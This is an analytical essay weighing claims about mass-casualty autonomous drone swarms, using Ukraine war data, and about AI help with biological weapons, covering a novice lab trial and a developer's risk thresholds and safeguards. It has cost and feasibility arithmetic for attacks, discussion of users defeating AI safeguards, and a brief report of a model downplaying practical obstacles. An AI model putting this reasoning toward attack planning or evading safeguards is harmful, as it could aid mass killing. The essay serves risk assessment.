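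The argument also doesn't require the weapons to have general intelligence. Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write and start the program, but they don't choose its moves, which depend on positions that nobody foresaw. Similarly, a weapon's software selects victims from what its camera records after launch. The software doesn't need self-awareness or hatred of people, because it only has to carry out a malicious user's instruction.

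According to Russell, all the component technologies existed by 2015. Quadcopters could fly through narrow windows in formation, software for self-driving cars could track pedestrians in video, and robots could map the inside of a building as they explored it. He told Scientific American that the technical task was "a graduate-student project". In the 2021 interview he estimated that in six to eight weeks three good students could build a single weapon able to find a particular ambassador inside the UN building.

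Going from one such weapon to 200,000 is a big step. In the same interview, Russell said he knew of no demonstration of a swarm of 10,000 working as a single tactical unit, though he thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce mass swarms in under two years. Two years later he told the Lords that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived. He attributed this partly to military caution about the laws of war and partly to talented researchers' reluctance to work on them. These explanations are compatible with his claim that the technology is easy, but they make that claim harder to test.

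An indiscriminate attack, however, may not need very sophisticated coordination. The drones mainly have to spread out, so that they don't all chase the same few people, and wait until their user releases them. They need to tell people apart only if the user wants to kill some and not others, a distinction that matters for the comparison with nuclear weapons.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

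Aguirre compares his hypothetical $40 million drone attack with a nuclear strike. He puts the cost of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development, and cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton explosion over downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000. On those figures, an $80 million warhead would cost $400 per person killed, the same as his drones. He concludes that the drones would be just as cost-effective to make and use, and far cheaper to develop.

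This comparison is much more sensitive to the success rate than the conclusion about cities. At a 5% success rate, the drones would cost as much per death as an $800 million warhead, so most warheads would be cheaper per death. But a terrorist cannot buy a warhead at any of these prices, and most governments could not develop one without being noticed. The drones' lower development cost probably matters more to them than the cost per death.

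Aguirre also argues that the drones would be safe to transport, hard to detect and easy to launch from a distance. He thinks that enough of them to kill 100,000 people could plausibly fit in a 40-foot shipping container. At his 50% success rate, the container would have to hold 200,000 drones, which leaves each one a space about seven centimetres on a side. Russell wrote in 2022 that a fully autonomous drone still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and power supply. He expected special-purpose chips to shrink the weapons to a few centimetres, at which point a million could fit in one container. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that an insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. However, getting a very small drone to its victim is harder than storing it.

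In the Future of Life Institute interview, Kallenborn said a swarm of a million drones could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he couldn't imagine one matching the largest hydrogen bombs. To kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did by the usual estimates, a million drones would need a success rate of roughly 7 to 14%, well below what Aguirre assumes. Russell answered that a swarm could still match the largest bombs in the area it affected, because it might control a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of the residents and staying as a threat to everybody else.

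A drone attack may also be harder to trace than a missile launch. Kallenborn notes that an attacker could release drones from a pickup truck and be gone before they struck. But he also thinks a large swarm would leave investigators plenty of evidence, because many drones would fall to the ground. An unreliable swarm would leave even more evidence, since 1.9 million drones fail in the 5% case and some would probably be intact enough to examine. Russell is less hopeful, because knowing where a weapon was made doesn't establish who used it. He gives the example of a mortar bomb made in Vietnam, which may have reached anyone through the arms market.

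### Why selectivity might make use more likely

Drones could kill only some of a city's people and leave the city intact, whereas a nuclear weapon kills whoever is nearby and wrecks the city. Aguirre acknowledges that this selectivity has advantages, since a fairly responsible army could restrict its attacks to soldiers, or to the leaders of a violent organisation, and could relatively easily exclude children. But he thinks it also makes anti-personnel autonomous weapons much more likely to be used than other weapons of mass destruction.

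One of Russell's reasons is that someone who would hesitate to kill everyone in a city may have fewer qualms about killing a group they already think deserves to die. Another is that a conqueror gains more from a working city than from radioactive ruins. He adds that drone conflicts could escalate smoothly, from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

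The moral part of this argument seems plausible for genocide, where the killers select their victims by group. It seems weaker for a terrorist who wants to frighten a whole country, because indiscriminate killing may serve that purpose better. Selectivity also lowers *f* in Aguirre's own arithmetic. If one person in ten belongs to the chosen group, a drone that meets people at random has to examine ten of them, on average, to find one victim, which takes time and battery power. Any recognition mistakes reduce the number of intended deaths further. A selective attack could therefore cost considerably more per intended death than an indiscriminate one and still be more attractive to the people most likely to order it.

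Tegmark thinks the users already exist. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he responded to a UN conference that ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. He said that slaughterbots were already killing innocent civilians and spreading to "bad actors", and urged governments to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. If he is right, some people are willing to use autonomous weapons on civilians, which gives some support to the premise about motive. But using a few at a time is much weaker evidence that anyone would buy and launch 200,000.

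## Defences, production and motive: objections and the evidence from drone warfare

When *Slaughterbots* came out in 2017, an order for 200,000 drones sounded fanciful. By 2026 Ukraine was making that many every seven to ten days. Its war with Russia is the best test so far of the argument about mass killing, but the test is indirect because human pilots fly most of the attack drones and most of the targets are soldiers who expect drone attacks.

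### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

Scharre set out the main objections in December 2017 in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he said that the film worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. His quarrel was with four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes from the article and which he considered questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst:

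1. Governments will build killer micro-drones in bulk, as weapons of mass destruction.
2. Nothing can effectively stop the drones.
3. Governments cannot prevent terrorists from getting military-grade weapons.
4. Terrorists can organise coordinated attacks on a large scale.

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied point by point in January 2018, and Scharre closed the exchange in February. In his last article, which CNAS excerpted as *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen. He thought these disagreements were as much about politics, sociology and how institutions react to technology as about science and engineering. That seems true of his doubts about governments and terrorists. But his confidence in defences is mostly a claim about engineering,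 and the war has produced a lot of evidence on it.

### Mass production came before autonomy

Russell and his three co-authors replied that small killer drones were already in mass production. In the extracts that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* reproduces, they gave the example of the Switchblade, an American drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, designed to attack people. They also mentioned a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that coordinated with one another in flight. These drones were unarmed, but Russell and his co-authors found it hard to see why anyone would need so many in close formation just for reconnaissance. They predicted that production would rise dramatically once autonomy let one operator launch thousands.

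Production did rise dramatically, but the rise did not depend on autonomy. The main weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target using the picture from an onboard camera. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, gives Ukraine's production target for 2025 as 4.5 million drones. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, expected seven million for 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Zelensky claimed production of ten million a year and a target of 20 million. A November report by РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, puts that year's output at eight to nine million FPVs.

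Russia's output seems to be of the same order. Federalna's *Ukrajina najavila povećanje proizvodnje dronova u odgovoru na rusku agresiju* (2026) reports a Ukrainian military estimate that Russia would make more than seven million FPVs in 2026. It also reports that Ukraine's defence minister hopes to overtake Russia in FPVs in 2027, which is odd if Ukraine has already made eight or nine million. Either Russia makes many more than the estimate or the sources count FPVs differently. All these numbers come from people in a war who have reasons to impress or alarm their audience, so they establish little more than the order of magnitude.

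Half of the assumption that Scharre called doubtful has therefore come true. Governments make small lethal drones in enormous numbers, but to fight other armies. Russell and his co-authors argued that a buyer could easily turn such weapons on civilians, and the war supports this. *Drone Wars*, an essay on the conflict, reports that drones now cause more civilian casualties than any other weapon. It also cites a UN inquiry into Russian drone attacks along 185 miles of the Dnipro river, which found "systematically coordinated actions designed to drive Ukrainians out". The attacks required willing pilots but no special weapon.

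Pilots remain important. LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says that humans steer most small drones for most of the flight and AI targeting handles only the last stretch. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast from January, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) were still discussing why full autonomy had not appeared. The V2U is an exception if Ukrainian intelligence describes it correctly.

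Drone swarms are also still rare. The experts whom The Cipher Brief consulted count as few as three drones as a swarm, a threshold that Perdix passed ten years ago. But most of the millions of drones in the production figures are each flown by their own pilot.

### How many drones it takes to hit one soldier

Several sources say that drones cause about 80% of casualties in the war. LSE IDEAS gives 80% as the upper end for Russian losses. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the share at about 80% and adds that drones account for 60 to 70% of Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, cites a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, but it is a share of strikes, many of which hurt nobody.

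The total is more useful for judging how well the weapons work. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and late October (*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). If Ukraine made drones at a steady rate of seven to ten million a year, it made about 19 to 27 drones per casualty over that period. This suggests a success rate of around 4 or 5% per drone, close to the pessimistic case in the cost calculation and far below Aguirre's 50%.

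This ratio is crude. Many drones only carry cameras, and others attack vehicles, shoot down other drones or are still in storage. Some of the 302,000 were presumably wounded and survived, so the ratio overstates how lethal drones are. Ukraine also has an interest in reporting a high count. Soldiers are much harder targets than civilians because they spread out, dig in and carry jammers, but they face skilled pilots who know roughly where to look. An autonomous weapon in a city would have easier targets but no pilot, and nobody has good evidence about which difference matters more.

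### The record of defences

Scharre called the film's depiction of helplessness a "farce". He pointed out that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and burn out small drones, and said that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film shows drones blasting through walls to let others in, but he thought more layers of defence would solve that problem.

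His critics compared this confidence with the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. The British had as strong a motive as anyone to find a defence, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, less than at the start. This shows that a motivated government can fail to build a defence quickly. But although nearly every bomber got through, the Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians, or roughly one per sortie, because shelters, evacuation and the bombers' poor aim limited the deaths.

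Air defences in the present war stop far more than 1.5%. In December, Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026) reported a statement by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, that his forces shoot down 80% of Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a time against well-defended Russian sites and about ten arrive, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. That is a failure rate of 90 to 93%. Choussat puts the share of drones that never reach a target at 75% for some types.

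Drapatyi described the remaining 20% as "a bloody awful situation" for air defence. In attacks this large, even a small share of drones getting through does a lot of damage. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) says that Ukraine reported downing 3,500 drones in May alone, and that Russia was then planning to raise the share of jet drones in its strikes to half because they are harder to intercept. Plichta, who studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025, found that they did severe harm to Russia even though they were vulnerable to air defence.

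Such results don't carry over neatly to mass killing. Ukraine often targets places full of flammable or sensitive material, where a few hits can set off much larger damage, so ten drones out of 150 may be enough to burn an oil depot. A slaughterbot's strike doesn't set off further damage in this way, so losing 90% of the drones would make a massacre ten times as expensive.

Some defences would fail against autonomous weapons in particular. Jamming, which Choussat regards as the most important anti-drone tool of the war, drowns out the pilot's radio link or feeds the drone false satellite positions. It does not work against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which pilots can steer from up to 40 kilometres away, and drowning out radio links would not stop a drone that operates without one. Full autonomy would therefore eliminate part of today's failure rate.

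Nets would still work, though only for the people under them. They now cover miles of Ukrainian roads, although Scharre's remark about chicken wire sounded flippant in 2017. Unmanned Airspace quotes RUSI's judgement that Russia has the most formidable anti-drone forces on earth, with jammers and short-range air defence throughout its army, "now ubiquitous netting" and armour on its vehicles, and infantry trained to fight drones. Russia took three years of heavy fighting to build these defences, and a city at peace would have almost none of them.

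Interceptors can cost far more than the drones they destroy. According to Choussat, the United States has been spending millions of dollars to shoot down Iranian Shahed drones over the Strait of Hormuz, although each Shahed costs only tens of thousands. The ratio would be far worse against a $500 drone. Small, low-flying drones are also hard to distinguish from birds and trees on radar. The 80% figure has an important limit, because large drones on long, fairly predictable flights give defenders time that a small drone launched nearby would not.

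Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, could in principle solve the cost problem by disabling many drones for little more than the price of the electricity. Choussat thinks electromagnetic pulses are the most promising defence, but expects buildings to shield drones that have already spread through a city. Militaries already use some microwave weapons against drones, but Choussat gives no figures for their success, so their effectiveness is the least certain part of the record.

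In *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017), a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, pointed out early on that police cannot fill a city's air with bullets or lasers, and that a million-dollar system an army considers cheap would be outrageously expensive for a town. He wanted governments to fund research into defences that might bruise a bystander but would not kill one. The evidence so far supports Scharre's claim that small drones can be beaten, but it also supports his critics' doubt that wide areas full of civilians could get the same protection soon.

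### Terrorist supply and coordination

Scharre thought governments could not keep killer drones from terrorists altogether, because the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was already too common to stop, much like cars, which terrorists also use to kill. But he doubted that terrorists would obtain military-grade weapons and use them in large coordinated attacks.

Russell and his co-authors answered that autonomous micro-drones would probably be cheaper than AK-47s. ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, which they thought was probably enough to buy millions of the weapons if the black market sold them. Prices in 2026 suggest that they underestimated the cost. An FPV drone costs about $500, and a chip that lets it track a target after losing contact costs about another $500, for a total of ten times what Aguirre assumed. Even if a quarter of these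 drones each killed one person, 100,000 deaths would take 400,000 drones and, with the same allowance for delivery, $800 million. ISIS could just about have afforded that, but it was also paying for a government and a war.

A smaller weapon might cost less, since an FPV must be able to damage vehicles as well as people. Weaver estimated in 2017 that he could make slaughterbots for about $200 each with a $10 million budget. Choussat guesses that a drone that could navigate inside a building would cost more, in the thousands of dollars. At $3,000 each, the same attack would cost $2.4 billion.

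Besides money, a group needs somebody willing to sell it the drones. By 2017, according to Weaver, drug cartels were producing armed drones and ISIS was turning commercial models into bombers. Choussat argues that controls will work badly because the parts are ordinary consumer goods, and he cites the failure of semiconductor sanctions to stop Russian production. These examples show that a determined group can get some drones, but not that it can get hundreds of thousands without an intelligence service noticing.

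In response to the doubt about coordination, the four authors argued that a state can attack with thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but a terrorist group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons. An arms race in these weapons would therefore shift power from states to groups that treaties do not restrain. In effect, the software would supply the coordination that terrorists lack. This is persuasive about what happens after launch, but not about the preparations, which people still have to make in secret.

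Scharre's last article began with two recent attacks, one by 13 home-made drones on Russian forces in Syria in January 2018 and the other by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Other accounts of the Syrian attack give ten drones. Both numbers are right, because there were two targets. Russia's defence ministry said that ten drones flew towards the Khmeimim air base and three towards the naval facility at Tartus, and that its forces took control of six of the 13 electronically and shot down the other seven.

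He predicted more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually attacks by swarms. But he thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that could reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction". A report from the same month, which War on the Rocks cites, was more pessimistic and predicted that terrorists would build swarms for rapid, coordinated attacks.

So far Scharre's forecast looks good. In September 2019 an attack on Saudi oil sites used 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, which were probably not fully autonomous, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, but the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. Operation Spiderweb, probably the best example of secretly placing drones deep inside an enemy's country, used 117 drones by Zelensky's count and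 took Ukraine's security service about a year and a half to prepare. Secretly placing 400,000 drones would be a different kind of task, even for a state.

### Choussat's case that massacre is easier than battle

Choussat argues that armies still rely on drone pilots, despite losing thousands of pilots and drones, because autonomous killing is harder in battle than in a massacre of civilians. A drone at the front has to distinguish a camouflaged friend from an enemy, see through decoys, avoid prepared defences and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle, sometimes while working with other drones that have different jobs. A drone for massacring civilians only has to recognise a human being and reach them. Choussat cites Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that a user who doesn't care about civilians can attack anything that moves.

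This inference seems sound, and it weakens an obvious objection to the whole argument. The lack of fully autonomous drones at the front is poor evidence that nobody could build them for murder. LSE IDEAS's estimate that success depends mostly on the pilot is also poor evidence of this, because it concerns the difficult kind of mission.

Choussat goes further and claims that the necessary technology is ready, or very nearly ready, for use. Drones have been able to map the inside of a building and find people there since at least 2022, but such models typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. He argues that a disposable weapon could do without most of the expensive parts, because it would not need to come back or recognise a surrender. The remaining step is to integrate guidance, sensors and a weapon into something small, cheap and efficient. That step also remained in 2015, when Russell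 judged the task easy, so it may be harder than either of them thinks.

Delivery and endurance are two reasons for doubt. According to Choussat, an FPV carrying its explosive flies for about 15 minutes, and a 30-gram micro-drone without one flies for about half an hour. Such drones have to start near their victims, so covering a large city would require many release points or larger craft to carry the drones in. The larger craft would face the air defences that stop most long-range drones, at least in a country that has them. Choussat thinks an attacker could make the available energy last much longer. Some of that may be possible, but no one has demonstrated it with thousands of drones at once.

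A third reason is that most people in a city are inside a building or a vehicle at any hour, and the first explosions would send many of the others indoors. Phones would spread the warning within minutes. Choussat accepts that many people would survive the first attack. In his scenario, more people die later, because the remaining drones make it too dangerous to go out for food or medical care. If this happened, the rule of one death per drone would no longer hold.

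The towns along the Dnipro come closest to testing this idea. Russian drones have made ordinary life there extremely dangerous, and many residents have left. But Russia can send new drones every day from across the river, while a terrorist would have only the first batch, whose batteries would run down as soldiers and engineers worked out how to clear the streets. A drone siege therefore seems much more plausible for a neighbouring state than for a small group, and a neighbouring state can also besiege a city with artillery.

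Finally, no such attack has happened in the nine years since the film, although the number of drones has grown enormously. This is some evidence against the more urgent warnings, but less than it seems, because even if the chance of an attack had been 28% every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of nine years without one. For most of that period, the weapons were also less capable than they are now. Choussat himself suggests that cheap swarms of thousands or millions could become available to everyone in 5, 10 or 15 years, so the absence of attacks so far does little to contradict him.

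### Who would prefer drones to the weapons they have

An attack needs someone who wants mass death and has no easier way to cause it. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bogosian doubts that autonomous weapons would make killing much worse than it already is. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit and describes how little moral deliberation goes into a bombardment. An observer requests fire, other people check the coordinates, and a gun crew carries out the order, so no single person decides whether the killing is right. If armies already work this way, replacing the soldiers removes less of a moral barrier than campaigners suppose.

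The killings in Rwanda in 1994 give him some support. Soldiers, militias and ordinary people killed at least half a million of their compatriots in about a hundred days, largely with machetes, clubs and guns. A government that can mobilise killers in such numbers doesn't need drones. In the comments under Bogosian's post, one writer makes a similar argument about price, objecting that a bullet costs a quarter of a dollar and a drone costs far more. Another answers that the main cost of shooting people is the labour. That answer is correct, and it implies that drones would most benefit people who have money but few willing killers.

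Choussat thinks fully autonomous drones would be only marginally useful to the United States and China for deterrence, since both have nuclear weapons. He expects more interest from hostile smaller states that want a deterrent of their own. Chemical weapons are difficult to spread over a whole city and invite heavy retaliation, while biological weapons act slowly and might spread back to the country that released them. A swarm could attack one city without spreading beyond it. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be a poor deterrent. Even if Choussat is right, a state that buys drones as a deterrent hopes never to launch them, so this motive better explains why a state would stockpile drones than why it would use them for mass killing.

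A stockpile could still leak or go to an ally. Readers discussing Choussat's argument under *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* disagreed about which armed groups would want such weapons. One pointed to Hezbollah, which already receives drones from Iran and would find it much easier to send them into Israel than to drive a truck across the border. Another replied that ISIS-style terrorists like trucks and knives because they are simple. In Nice in 2016, one driver in a rented lorry killed 86 people, so someone planning a similar attack has little reason to spend years assembling a swarm.

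Hezbollah is the more worrying example, since it has enemies it cannot easily reach and a state that arms it. But that state would have to expect retaliation for any massacre its weapons made possible, which is presumably one reason sponsors of armed groups tend to hold back their worst weapons. A rich cult such as Aum Shinrikyo would not be restrained in this way. It wanted mass death and had plenty of money but few people prepared to kill, so in theory drones would have suited it almost perfectly. But it would have had to spend most of its fortune buying or building hundreds of thousands of them in secret.

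Better drones might make it harder to build weapons in secret. One commenter on Bogosian's post argues that if insect-sized drones become cheap enough for terrorists, the police will have them too and can use them to find the workshops. The same commenter thinks new weapons seldom shift the balance between types of groups, because rival groups adopt them too. Another objects that guns, explosives and nuclear weapons all increased the number of civilians that a group of a given size could kill. Both can be right, because a police force with excellent surveillance may catch most plotters and still miss the one group that a foreign government supplies with finished weapons.

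## AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death, but its sarin attack in Tokyo killed far fewer people than it intended, partly because its scientists made the weapon badly. A group with the same aim today could ask an AI system for help. In such cases the AI answers questions, while people plan the attack, build and control the weapon, and choose the victims.

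Researchers use the word "uplift" for the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that people who study human performance use the same word for any gain from AI, harmless or not. In both senses, uplift is measured against what people could do without the model, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find may give detailed information about weapons and still provide no uplift.

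The argument has four premises:

1. The model knows enough about making the weapon.
2. It gives correct advice to the person asking.
3. It complies, or the user defeats its safeguards.
4. The user can carry the advice out, which takes materials, equipment and skill.

As with drones, an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out. The worry is that the people who want to cause mass death are mostly not the people who know how, and a good enough AI adviser could give them that knowledge. The first two premises concern the AI's competence, and the third concerns its obedience to its user. A chatbot that refuses to help is obeying its developer instead of its user.

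### Error as an accidental safeguard

Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that the model's advice on each step is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the advice is right on all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A student could still find such a model useful, but an attacker who relied on it would fail about two times in three. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance that all the advice is right rises to about 90%.

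The user's own mistakes make success even less likely. If the user carries out each step correctly 80% of the time, the chance of completing all ten steps is about 4% with 90% accurate advice and about 11% with perfect advice. Perfect advice nearly triples the chance of success, but the user would still fail about nine times in ten.

Real projects may have more than ten critical parts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a rubric of 14 elements that a written plan should contain to succeed in a laboratory. If a model got each element right 90% of the time, about 23% of its plans would have all 14 right.

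This calculation overstates the protection, because it assumes that one wrong answer ends the project. In practice a user can notice that something has gone wrong and try again. Let *a* be the accuracy of the advice and *c* the share of errors that the user notices. With one retry after each error noticed, the chance of getting a step right is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *a*. Over ten steps, and leaving the user's own mistakes aside, this gives:

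| Accuracy per step | User notices no errors | User notices half | User notices all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

A user who notices every error does as well with a 90% accurate model as a user who notices none does with a 99% accurate one. Novices probably fall nearer the left of the table and experts nearer the right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found this pattern when experts and non-experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Until someone objected, the model also tended to reassure people that practical obstacles were unimportant.

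Retrying has other limits. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, so its errors may not be independent. A failed attempt also takes time and money, and it may injure the person making it or attract police attention.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the companies' safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), so the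 trial assumed the third premise.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Too few people succeeded in either group to tell which group did better.

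Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The proportion of people who reached each intermediate stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

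The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The study's other limits mean it could overstate or understate the risk. Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so a more skilled user might have got more help from the same models. The most important limit is that the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be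 suitable as a worst-case estimate.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

One reading of the trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and no chatbot can supply. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see things done. If this were the whole explanation, better models would change little.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another cause. Their analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked at a task that began with choosing the right materials and procedure. Participants needed only a computer for this step, so a good model should have been able to help. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the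 right materials, but many of them had requested a long list that happened to include the right items, and then used the wrong ones.

By the new count, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, 33 used the right ones, 29 of those also used the right procedure, and 12 finished the task. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed even with the right materials and procedure. Still, this is probably the clearest example of error acting as an accidental safeguard, and that safeguard is already disappearing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly worded questions better.

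Other evidence suggests that AI helps more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Even on a computer, long tasks remain harder than short ones. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. The step calculation would predict this, though a single task is weak evidence.

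A laboratory trial of late-2026 models would resolve more of the uncertainty than any of the evidence above. Reflection's trial of Beam compared written plans for only one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result, but the company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### What the developers decided in 2026

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before such trials can finish. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major biological or chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern. Anthropic has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially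 catastrophic results. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution and doesn't contradict the trial in Boston. Anthropic says of the similar Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, so the company assumes that it does and adds the corresponding safeguards.

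In June Anthropic called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. One of the three chemistry experts gave it 0.

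A defensive exercise about a crop disease was more worrying for the higher threshold, because graders could not reliably tell plans by general biologists with AI help from plans by specialists with AI help. But when Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not cross CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quotes some of the results. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 two months earlier. The model seems to save a great deal of labour, but mostly on plans that would not work, since no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

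### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not specified what result would have crossed the threshold. His larger objection is that each model looks like a modest improvement on the last, until someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses and the change turns out to be large. He is not convinced that current tests would reveal such a change in advance.

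The arithmetic partly supports him. Raising the success rate for each step from 90% to 99% looks like a small gain in a test of single steps, but over ten steps it turns a project that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Even without a new model, better software around an existing one, or users who have learned to check its answers, would have a similar effect after testing ended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the models to improve rapidly too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if the present trend continues.

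*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but considers the testing too shallow for stronger models. Anthropic relied heavily on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts and disclosed no independent check of it. The reviewers estimate that in one automated test, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do.

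Tests could give earlier warning if they measured progress through each stage of a task, since the Boston trial found differences there that final success rates did not show. This would help with gradual improvement, but less so if a single remaining weakness blocks every project and then disappears.

### How far safeguards can be trusted

As models become more knowledgeable and accurate, protection depends more on whether they refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary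 research.

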